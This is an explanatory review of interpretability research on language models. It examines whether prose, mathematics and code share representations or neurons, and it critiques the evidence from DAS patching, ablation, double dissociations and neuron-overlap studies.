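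DAS tends to find such directions because its usual objective rewards larger effects. In one test by Tanyel and Ayvaz on the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of the full replacement removed most of the excess in their experiments. A larger effect than whole-state patching is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a variable more cleanly, and studies that report a learned direction should also report the whole-state effect.

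Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS uses hidden routes by planting some in four language models. The planted routes were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. Switching them off showed which patches depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when DAS was trained with the routes present, 81–100% of its successes depended on them, as long as the routes produced abnormal values in individual neurons. For subject-verb agreement, the share was usually much lower, between 0.2% and 76%.

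Abnormal activations were a poor guide to which successful interventions to distrust. In the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted route tended to leave activations at the patched location closer to normal than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting neurons in later layers to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared.

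In models with nothing planted, this check found that at most 0.8% of standard interventions' successes depended on abnormal neuron values. The share was higher for DAS when it had to avoid the main directions for a variable. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on abnormal values when the search excluded the top principal component. But the check caught at most 2.6% of planted routes that use unusual combinations of individually normal values, so standard interventions could still depend on such routes.

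### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even if the losses of 0.8 and 0.1 are genuine in both directions, with normal activations and no damage to the answer format, they don't prove that the model has separate modules for reasoning and code. The psychologist David Plaut made this point in 1995 with a simulated network that read concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones impaired concrete words more, even though neither set was a module for one kind of word.

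A language model could behave in the same way. Prose deduction and routine code might both use attention to distant tokens and patterns stored in feed-forward blocks, with deduction relying more on the attention and code more on the stored patterns. Damaging each mechanism in turn could then produce a double dissociation. That would reveal a real difference in how the tasks use the model, but it would be wrong to call the two mechanisms a reasoning module and a code module.

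Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the tails of a bell curve. Among many lesions, a few will happen to harm one task more, and a few the other. Suppose the difference between two normalised losses varies across random subspaces with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 1,000 such differences would typically be around 0.3, so an experimenter who tested that many subspaces and published the most selective ones could make a difference of 0.3 look impressive. The difference of 0.7 in the worked example would be much harder to explain this way. *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks* raises the question of whether dissociations in small networks trained on two tasks would persist in larger and more realistic ones.

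Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied lesion methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip used in early Atari consoles and removed its transistors one at a time while it ran each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be naive to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game.

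A programming benchmark is like one of these games because solving it takes many operations at once. Removing C might ruin performance on the benchmark by disrupting something as simple as counting open brackets. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have learned more from lesions if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. This supports testing language models on narrow, contrasting tasks, which researchers can design freely. Jonas and Kording also argue that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding how it works.

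Other researchers defend lesion evidence more strongly. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) accept that connectionist networks blur the boundaries between modules, but expect the behaviour of damaged systems to keep constraining theories about those systems. They support this with models of two parts of the spelling process. The psychologist Nick Chater takes a middle position. He argues that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers must weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

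This seems right for language models too. A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one ability is simply easier to disrupt than the other, but it doesn't show whether the two abilities use separate modules, rely unequally on shared parts, or are arranged in some other way. Further experiments can narrow down the possibilities.

### Controls for a sound study

The most basic controls are random subspaces of the same rank as R, but this test is often too easy to pass because they contain very little of the variance in the activations. If R contains 20% of the variance, removing it will probably do more damage than removing a random subspace, whatever R represents. As with measures of overlap, it is better to draw the controls from the covariance of the activations. For an intervention, they should also remove about as much variance as R does on the same tokens. Several hundred of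 these controls give a distribution of losses on each task. If training or a long search produced R, some of the controls should come from an equally long search with shuffled labels, because optimisation can find subspaces that look selective but that random draws almost never produce.

A dose curve shows whether the selectivity depends on one setting. The experimenter replaces h with h − αUUᵀ(h − μ), increases α from 0 to 1, and plots the loss on every task. Increasing the rank of the subspace gives a second curve. If removing R makes deduction fail first and removing C makes routine code fail first, over a wide range of doses, then unequal task difficulty is a poor explanation. The case for separation is much weaker if the selectivity appears at only one dose, or if both tasks collapse at a slightly higher dose.

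As with probes, the test problems should be of kinds that the study did not use to find the subspace or choose its layer, rank and dose. For reasoning, that means held-out kinds of deduction, and for code, held-out programming languages and libraries. The study also needs tasks that neither ablation should impair, such as factual recall and ordinary prose.

Repeating the extraction with different random seeds and samples shows whether the subspace is stable within one model, but finding out whether the result is general requires testing other models. In Pythia-6.9B, for instance, Liu and Chen's restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded a single principal component. None of those successes depended on abnormal neuron values, but some of the successes in Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, did.

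## Do prose, mathematics and code share a subspace for reasoning?

If a model reasons with the same machinery in every notation, its activations for a given inference should have something in common whether the inference is written in English, mathematical symbols or Python. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for this common part using 18 reasoning concepts, such as transitive ordering, finding a greatest common divisor, and modus ponens (concluding Q from "if P then Q" and P). They generated three instances of each concept, with different numbers or entities, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python, mathematical notation, and a structured list of steps. They then ran the 324 texts through five base models (models not trained to follow instructions) of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

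Yuan and Su recorded the activation at the last token of each text. They designed each text to include its conclusion, so the models didn't have to solve anything, and none wrote a program. The study is about how models represent reasoning they read.

### What the activations have in common

The first analysis used RSA to test whether texts with the same concept, or the same form, have similar activations. At the best layer, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.20 for concept, depending on the model, and between 0.43 and 0.53 for form.

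The gap between the correlations for concept and form is smaller than it looks, because neither can reach 1 and the maximum is lower for concept. If a fraction p of all pairs of texts match, the correlation can be at most √(3p(1 − p)). About 5% of pairs share a concept, which gives a maximum of 0.39, and about 16% share a form, which gives 0.64. When the correlations are converted into probabilities, a pair with the same concept was closer together than a pair with different concepts 63% to 76% of the time, while a pair with the same form was closer than a pair with different forms 84% to 91% of the time. So form has more influence on the activations, but concept has a clear effect too.

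A probe trained to identify the concept in one form also beat chance (5.6%) on other forms, with accuracy ranging from 32.7% in GPT-2 XL to 60.3% in Mistral-7B. Some information about each concept therefore carries over between forms, but it may not be the reasoning. The printed Python example is a function called `modus_ponens`, and the structured version of the same inference includes the label "Rule: MP". Arithmetic texts can also contain the same numbers in different forms. A classifier given only the words and symbols would show how much of the transfer these cues explain.

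To extract the common part, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and instances, then took the first ten principal components of the 18 averages. In this 10-dimensional subspace, a pair with the same concept was closer than a pair with different concepts 91% to 98% of the time. When the same comparison was made for form instead of concept, the figure was 51% to 59%, where 50% is chance. But Yuan and Su built and tested the subspace on the same texts, and averaging over forms cancels most differences between forms by design.

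A more convincing test built the subspace from nine concepts and applied it to the other nine. The concept correlation was 0.28 to 0.33 in the three models with printed results. If this comparison used only the held-out texts, same-concept pairs were closer 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 63% to 76% for the same models' full activations. The subspace therefore generalizes beyond the concepts used to build it. It also arranged the 324 texts similarly in different models, with average canonical correlations of 0.79 to 0.92. The models could agree because they represent reasoning similarly, or simply because they all represent the topic.

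### The gap between prose and code

Yuan and Su next replaced the whole last-token activation for a text in one form with the activation for the same concept in another form. They measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, averaged over the layers they tested:

| Model | English into maths | English into Chinese | English into Python | Python into maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
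| GPT-2 XL | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The overlap was three to four times as high from English to mathematics as from English to Python. Yuan and Su attribute this to a difference in notation. In their account, prose and mathematics are compatible because both are declarative, stating facts and what follows from them, while code is procedural, giving steps to carry out.

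The Chinese results are a problem for this account. Chinese prose is as declarative as English prose, yet in every model English was less compatible with Chinese than with mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap with English was 0.27 for Chinese and 0.68 for mathematics.

A simpler explanation is that the score partly measures what kind of text usually comes next. The last token's activation in the final layer determines the model's next-token prediction, so replacing it with the activation from the source text makes the model predict whatever would follow the source text. Replacing it a few layers earlier probably has a similar effect. Chinese characters tend to follow a Chinese sentence, and a line break or more code tends to follow a Python function. English sentences and lines of mathematics may have more similar continuations. The useful baseline would be the overlap between the model's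 predictions for the two texts without patching.

Other results in the study don't suggest that code is sharply separated from prose and mathematics. Peak CKA was 0.76 to 0.83 for pairs of symbolic systems (prose, code and mathematics) and 0.75 to 0.87 for pairs of human languages. However, the values for symbolic systems average the prose–mathematics pair with the pairs that include code, so the values for code alone could be lower.

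### Do the texts express the same reasoning?

In the English version of modus ponens, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and the conclusion is that the ground is wet. The mathematical version also has premises and a conclusion, but it doesn't mention rain. The Python version doesn't mention rain either, and only defines a function with two inputs, `p` and `q`, whose body is `return q if p else None`. Nothing calls the function, so the program contains no asserted premises and no conclusion.

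The English texts are therefore arguments, while the Python texts are function definitions. Low overlap between them could come from this difference in purpose, from the syntax of code, or from the difference between stating facts and giving steps. The high overlap between English and mathematics is also hard to interpret, because several of the English examples in the paper's list of concepts consist largely of symbols, including an expression to calculate and a statement of De Morgan's laws. If the full texts resemble these examples, part of the overlap comes from shared notation.

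The declarative–procedural account could be tested by varying style and notation independently, with the same facts and the same conclusion each time:

| | Declarative | Procedural |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | The ground is wet if it rains. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | Check whether it is raining. It is, so record that the ground is wet. |
| **Code** | Prolog, a logic programming language: a rule that rain implies wet ground, the fact that it is raining, and the conclusion | Python: set `rain` to true, test it, and set `wet` to true |

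If Yuan and Su are right, the procedural English should be more compatible with the Python than with the declarative English. If code notation is what matters, the Prolog and the Python should be more compatible with each other than with the English.

### Does the model use the shared subspace?

Yuan and Su also patched only the ten-dimensional subspace, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and this preserved 90% to 96% of the top ten tokens. Patching ten random directions instead preserved about 99%, and a patch that did nothing would preserve 100%. Preservation alone is therefore very weak evidence for the conclusion they draw from it, that the subspace is "causally sufficient for cross-form reasoning".

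The experiment would give a high score whether or not the model uses the subspace. Suppose each activation is the sum of a concept part c and a form part f. The English and mathematical texts about modus ponens have the same c, so their activations differ only in f. Yuan and Su built the subspace to leave f out. Patching it therefore changes almost nothing, and the output would stay the same even if later layers ignored c.

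As a control, they patched the ten directions along which the activations vary most. This preserved only 60% to 74% of the tokens:

| Model | Shared subspace patched | 95% interval for shared subspace | Highest-variance directions patched | Whole activation patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.904 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.645 | 0.474 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.922 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.595 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.632 | 0.478 |
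| Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.641 | 0.465 |

The control shows that not every set of ten directions can be swapped safely. But form accounts for most of the variation in these activations, so the highest-variance directions mostly carry f, and patching them changes the activation much more. The ordering in the table could therefore reflect only how far each patch moved the activation. For example, if the squared distance between the English and mathematical activations were 100, ten random directions out of 4,096 would account for about 0.24 of it on average, while the shared subspace might account for 5 and the highest-variance directions for 60. Reporting these distances and using controls that move the activation equally far would test this explanation.

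A better experiment would patch in a *different* concept. If later layers use the subspace to identify the inference in a text, copying the subspace's value from an English text about common divisors into a mathematical text about modus ponens should change the output in a predictable way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) includes this kind of comparison for arithmetic neurons, with matched, mismatched and random patches. Yuan and Su report no mismatched patches.

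Ablation gives some evidence that the models use these directions. Yuan and Su projected out the shared subspace and measured the change in the next-token distribution as a KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. It was 0.43 in GPT-2 XL and between 0.05 and 0.14 in the other models. In a choice between two tokens, a fall in one token's probability from 50% to 35% gives a divergence of about 0.05, so the effect is modest but not negligible. Removing a five-dimensional subspace for form had a larger effect in every model, with divergences from 0.70 to 2.02.

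These figures don't show that the ablation impaired reasoning. The researchers designed the texts to include their conclusions, so a different next token doesn't necessarily mean a failed inference. They didn't ablate random directions for comparison. They also set the components to zero instead of to their average values, which may have disrupted the models for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

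### Estimates outside their confidence intervals

In all five models, the preservation score for the shared subspace is above its 95% confidence interval. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score is 0.943 and the interval's upper limit is 0.90. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the published code computes the interval by resampling the concepts, averaging the scores each time, and taking the middle 95% of those averages. The original average should fall well inside that range, so the scores and intervals almost certainly come from different sets of results.

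The estimates seem to come from patches from English into mathematics at the best layer. A breakdown by type of reasoning, labelled as covering those patches, gives the same overall means for Mistral-7B, 0.955 for the shared subspace and 0.557 for the whole activation. If the estimates do come from those patches, the headline range of 90% to 96% describes only the most compatible pair at a favourable layer and doesn't include code. The intervals may instead cover all the layers, or all four pairs of forms.

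This explanation doesn't fully account for the figures. The whole-activation score from English into mathematics averaged 0.726 across layers in Mistral-7B, so 0.557 at the "best" layer is surprisingly low. It would make sense if that layer were a late one, since scores fell with depth. The five values in the breakdown also average 0.950, not 0.955. Only the raw scores for each layer and pair of forms could resolve these discrepancies. Until then, the intervals are more cautious than the estimates, although they have the same problem of interpretation.

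### Evidence that middle layers share meanings

Other studies make it more plausible that models share some representations across notations. Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) that middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even when one is prose and another is code. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to see which word the activation is closest to. At a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle-layer activations were closer to the English word "and" than to the actual next token, and only in the last layers did the Python token become closer.

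This English-like representation also affected the code. Python's `range` function accepts either an end point or both a start and an end. Wu and colleagues added a direction built from the words "start" and "end" to a middle layer for 159 calls with only an end point. At the best strength, this changed 67% of the calls to the version with both. A direction defined by English words can therefore control a small choice in a program. But the researchers couldn't find similar representations for whole functions and their English specifications, because the correspondence was "often too abstract and non-exact". The same problem may affect Yuan and Su's texts.

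Abstract patterns also carry over between sets of words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, compared sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. The representations of the two vocabularies were more alike in the middle layers, where a probe trained on one also recognised the patterns in the other more accurately. Using different words avoids the problem of shared vocabulary, but repeating a pattern is much simpler than making a deduction, and the researchers leave code generation to future work.

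Transfer seems to work better between programming languages than between prose and code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) compared programs that solve the same problem in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. In Llama-3.1-8B, the programs' representations were most similar in layers 8 to 15, where a probe was also least accurate at recovering details of syntax. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) likewise found that similarity peaks in the middle layers, and that training on equivalent programs in several languages increases it.

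Yuan and Su see the results of Yin and colleagues as support for their own account, since these languages are all largely procedural. But equivalent programs are also more alike than an argument and a function definition are. The parallel programs in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, had the same structure and even the same variable names. Python aligned least with the other languages, so it represents code poorly on its own.

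Similarity scores between languages also need careful controls. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found average cosines of 0.74 to 0.98 between randomly paired programs, so a high cosine between equivalent programs means little. Yin and colleagues used uncorrected cosines. Length is another confound. In one model, the correlation between the length of a language's programs and their similarity to English descriptions was as strong as 0.96. After Diera and colleagues controlled for both problems, Python, Ruby, Kotlin and JavaScript were among the languages closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were the farthest. All of these languages are mainly procedural, so a single divide between declarative and procedural notation can't explain the differences among them.

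The same study still found a gap between prose and code. The researchers mapped representations into a common space and searched 100 programs for the one that solved a given problem. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the right program, so random guessing would average about 0.05. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average was 0.263 when the query was a solution in another programming language and 0.132 when it was the English description. This gap too could reflect a difference in content, because a description covers only what a program should do, while a solution also contains the method.

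The position of the shared layers varies between models. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found the clearest signals for programming constructs at about layers 17 to 19 in one code model and layers 6 to 7 in another. A study that tests only one fixed "middle" layer could therefore find sharing in one model and miss it in another.

### Editing the program a model will write

The strongest evidence for a reusable representation comes from an experiment in which models wrote programs. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) gave models an English description of a task, followed by a few tokens that were the same in every prompt. They then blocked access to the description, so the models had to rely on what they had stored at those later tokens.

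The researchers edited this stored information. For example, to change a Java program that sums digits into one that multiplies them, they could take the average difference in stored information between the two tasks in prompts for other programming languages, then add it to the stored information for the Java prompt. They counted an edit as successful only if the new program passed six unit tests. In three recent models with 26 to 31 billion parameters, edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the same language. They failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

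This design avoids the main weakness of Yuan and Su's patching test. The edit changes the task, so an edit that leaves the output unchanged counts as a failure, and the tests check what the program does instead of which token comes next. The results show that the models represented the required computation in a form they could use in several programming languages. But the trials covered only four tasks, and the prompts that supplied the edits used the same wording as the prompts that received them. All the prompts asked for code, so the experiment can't show whether a model would use the same representation to work out an answer in prose.

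### How the results could fit together

Smooth transfer and a sharp gap around code could be compatible if activations have a shared part for content and a larger part for the text that comes next. Yuan and Su replaced the whole activation and scored the next token, which emphasises the part for upcoming text. Christensen and colleagues changed only the difference between two tasks and scored the finished program, which emphasises the shared content. Differences between the models may also matter, since Yuan and Su's largest had 8 billion parameters. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing texts that don't say the same thing.

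There is fairly good evidence that prose, mathematics and code share representations of content. This does not establish that they share reasoning, because a model could represent a problem or its result the same way in every notation and still reason differently in each.

It would help to copy the result of a comparison from a prose run into a run where the model writes a program, as with the puzzle about Ann and Bob. The problem might be to schedule three jobs whose order depends on which of two deadlines comes first. The program would have to hard-code the schedule, so that the model must do the reasoning itself. The copy would also have to come from a layer where the model has already compared the deadlines, because an earlier copy could change the schedule by transferring the deadlines themselves.

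## Do reasoning tasks and code tasks depend on the same neurons?

Researchers test whether reasoning and code tasks depend on the same neurons by identifying the neurons that matter most for each task, counting how many matter for both, and changing one task's neurons while the model does the other. Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Of the 20 formal reasoning tasks, nine test arithmetic, four test logic and seven test what they call code and algorithms.

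### Overlap among 46 tasks

For each task, Han and colleagues used pairs of problems that are almost identical but have different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". They then used attribution patching to score every neuron:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient here is of the model's preference between the two answers, so a neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two problems and that difference affects the answer. The researchers computed the scores at the last token of the prompt, summed them over all pairs, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

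They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the two sets are the same size, tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains share about 6%.

The researchers then ran the model on one task while setting another task's top neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

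| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This is good evidence that formal reasoning and language rely on different top neurons, because the effect is small in both directions. But the domains aren't isolated from each other. Two random sets of 0.1% would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance. The contrast also weakens as the sets grow:

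| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Accuracy lost within domains (Qwen2.5-32B) | Accuracy lost across domains (Qwen2.5-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

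A small number of specialised neurons seem to sit on top of a much larger population that many tasks use.

The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing one formal task's neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points when the new values came from the alternative problem, but by only 8.0 points with the neurons' average values and 6.2 with zeros. Han and colleagues explain that values from the alternative problem push the model towards the wrong answer. The larger loss therefore shows how strongly these neurons can influence the answer, while the smaller ones are a better guide to how much the model relies on them. With all three methods, scores in other domains fell much less, by between 0.6 and 2.7 points.

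### Does code belong with arithmetic and logic?

In all five Python tasks, the model has to give the output of a short program. The other two tasks in the code group, sorting numbers and filling gaps in number sequences, don't contain code. The study therefore covers only code comprehension.

Even for comprehension, reasoning and code tasks could use largely separate neurons despite the average overlap of 14.2% among formal tasks. Han and colleagues say that maths and code share many more neurons than maths and physical reasoning do, but they give numbers only for whole domains and show individual pairs of tasks in a diagram. The 20 formal tasks form 190 pairs, of which 63 are within one family (arithmetic, logic, or code and algorithms) and 127 mix families. The average would still be 14.2% if the mixed pairs overlapped by only 3.1%, as formal tasks do with other domains, and the same-family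 pairs overlapped by 36.6%. That isn't far-fetched, since some of these tasks are nearly the same, such as adding two numbers and adding three.

A clustering analysis makes such a clean split unlikely. The researchers grouped the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone and compared the result with their four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78. If the five Python tasks had left the formal cluster together, the index could have reached only 0.71, even with every other task still grouped with the rest of its domain. So most of the code tasks probably did stay with arithmetic and logic. They could still split off if the analysis allowed five or six clusters. (Kean and Boix-Adsera address the related question of whether logic separates from arithmetic by ablating a subspace for logic.)

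Another difficulty is that some of the programs contain arithmetic. In the loop task, the model has to multiply a series of numbers and answer, say, 120. This task would share neurons with arithmetic even if the model read Python with an entirely different set. Three of the other tasks are more informative because their answers are words:

- **List indexing:** the program picks an item from a list, such as "apple" from five fruits.
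- **Conditionals:** the program compares a score with a threshold and returns "win" or "lose".
- **Strings and data structures:** the program does things like look up a word in a dictionary or swap two variables.

If these three tasks overlap with arithmetic about as much as the loop task does, the model probably uses some of the same neurons to follow a program and to do a calculation. If they overlap much less, the loop task's overlap more likely comes from the arithmetic in its programs. We can't tell which is true from the averages, but we could from Han and colleagues' data.

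The type of answer could also affect which neurons two tasks share. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to write its answer, so neurons that help it write numbers could score highly for both addition and loops, regardless of how it computes those numbers. The study's controls don't rule this out. One accounts for similarity between the prompts, but not between the answers. Sentence embeddings of the prompts recovered the four domains much less well than neuron overlap did (0.39 against 0.78), and belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity.

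The other control is GPT-2, a small, old model that failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Han and colleagues conclude that these finer divisions come from actually solving the problems. However, GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, so neurons that produce different answers had little effect. The finer divisions would therefore have been missing in GPT-2 even if they came only from the type of answer.

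### The precedent in the human brain

Han and colleagues grouped code with arithmetic and logic because of research on people. Ivanova and colleagues had 24 adults predict the output of Python programs and 19 do the same in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Python evoked a stronger response than equivalent sentences in 17 of the 20 regions of the brain's multiple demand network. The response was about as strong when the programs manipulated text as when they did maths, so arithmetic inside the programs can't explain it. It would be useful to compare text and maths programs in language models too.

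The multiple demand network supports more than formal reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues located it by having people memorise the positions of squares on a grid, and they found no region in it that specialises in code. They liken code comprehension to intuitive physical inference, another ability they say the network broadly supports, whereas Han and colleagues assign physical reasoning to a separate network. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner, and that their domains are hypotheses about which network each task would use.

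The brain studies also found differences within the network. The content of the Python problems mainly engaged the left hemisphere, as maths and logic do, but interpreting the code engaged both hemispheres. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports that code overlapped more with logic than with maths, and that activity patterns in the network differed between programs with `for` loops and programs with `if` statements. Two tasks can therefore share a brain network but be processed differently within it. Similarly, two functions in a model can use the same neurons but occupy different subspaces, as in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

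### The same sum in symbols, words and Python

Naganna and colleagues avoid the problem of programs that happen to contain arithmetic by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied with the notation. The largest model, Llama-3-8B, solved 96.9% of the multiplication problems in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

They first trained probes to predict the answer from the residual stream at the last token. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on new problems first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three notations. They then looked for important neurons from layer 16 onwards. They used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then patched each of these individually to rank them exactly. The neurons near the top of all three rankings formed the shared set, which has 784 neurons for addition.

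The overlap between notations was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and it declined as the researchers included less important ones. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with averages quickly damaged the model's answers, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the shared neurons and averaging out the other feed-forward neurons in these layers. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right answer when the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer.

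These tests left the attention heads and all the earlier layers intact. A model might well use one set of early neurons to interpret a Python expression and another to interpret a story about apples, then pass the numbers to the same late neurons. Naganna and colleagues' claim that the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient therefore applies only to the feed-forward blocks of the late layers.

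### The calculation or just the answer?

Naganna and colleagues found calculations that a model got right in Python or in words but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but activations from code gave less consistent results. The researchers conclude that the failures come from different states of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each notation.

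But the repair could work simply because the copied activations contain the answer. Two calculators can have completely different chips and the same kind of display. Copying the display from the one that got the sum right would correct the other, but it wouldn't show that they calculate in the same way.

The neurons' behaviour fits this explanation quite well. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by the arithmetic patterns that activate it most, such as results in a certain range or operands with a certain digit. For addition in Llama-3-8B, between 75% and 81% of the labels, depending on notation, describe the result rather than the numbers being added. Copying hundreds of neurons that respond to features of the result could easily be enough to specify it.

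In one of the study's two controls, the researchers copied the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which corrected almost nothing. This shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not whether the chosen neurons calculate the answer or only carry it.

The other control uses a *mismatched* donor, a successful run on a different calculation, and could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the failed problem is 31 + 12 and the donor is 20 + 48. The model should now output 43 if the copied activations put it into a state in which it adds correctly, and 68 if they carry the donor's answer. Naganna and colleagues describe this control but report no results for it, so the question remains open. A donor such as 20 + 23, which has the right answer but different operands, would also be informative. If it repaired the failure as well as a matched donor does, the answer alone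 would be enough for the repair.

However, neurons that carry the answer may also help calculate it. Naganna and colleagues build on earlier work that describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might promote results between 40 and 50 and another results that end in 3, so together they would pick out 43. On this view, neurons that respond to the result carry out the last step of the calculation. Some of the copied neurons also come from layers 16 to 18, before the layers where the probes could reliably read the answer. Copying neurons from only those layers would more strictly test whether notations share the calculation itself.

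The experiment shows that a model uses largely the same late-layer neurons to finish a sum in all three notations. It doesn't show that the model reaches that point in the same way each time. The researchers also didn't test whether these neurons matter for programs without arithmetic.

### Neurons for particular programming languages

Yin and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for code itself and tested them while models wrote programs. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation on existing code by the size of the gradient of the model's prediction error. They counted a neuron as specific to a programming language if its score for that language was among the highest overall and at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.7% of neurons met these criteria for any of the five languages tested, and about another 0.9% scored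 highly in all five.

The researchers set each group of neurons to zero and had the model write programs for HumanEval-X, a benchmark that poses the same problems in several languages. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved within three attempts:

| Neurons set to zero | Number of neurons | Go | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8% | 46.3% | 49.4% |
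| Specific to Go | 315 | 4.3% | 44.5% | 49.4% |
| Random | 315 | 32.9% | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| Specific to Python | 4,656 | 26.8% | 7.9% | 36.6% |
| Random | 4,656 | 31.1% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Shared by all five languages | 12,087 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 12,087 | 8.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% |

Without 315 of its neurons, the model could hardly write a working Go program, but it still solved nearly as many of the same problems in Python as before, so it must still have been able to work out a method. These neurons seem to matter for putting a solution into Go, and the *shared reasoning* hypothesis predicts this kind of separation between reasoning and writing code. However, the scores don't show how the Go programs failed. The model might have made syntax errors or stopped recognising that it should write Go at all.

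The separation between programming languages was less clear. Removing the Python neurons from Llama-3.1-8B also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, although doing the same in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely affected JavaScript. That removal lowered Qwen's Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.9%. More than half of the loss may therefore have little to do with which neurons were removed.

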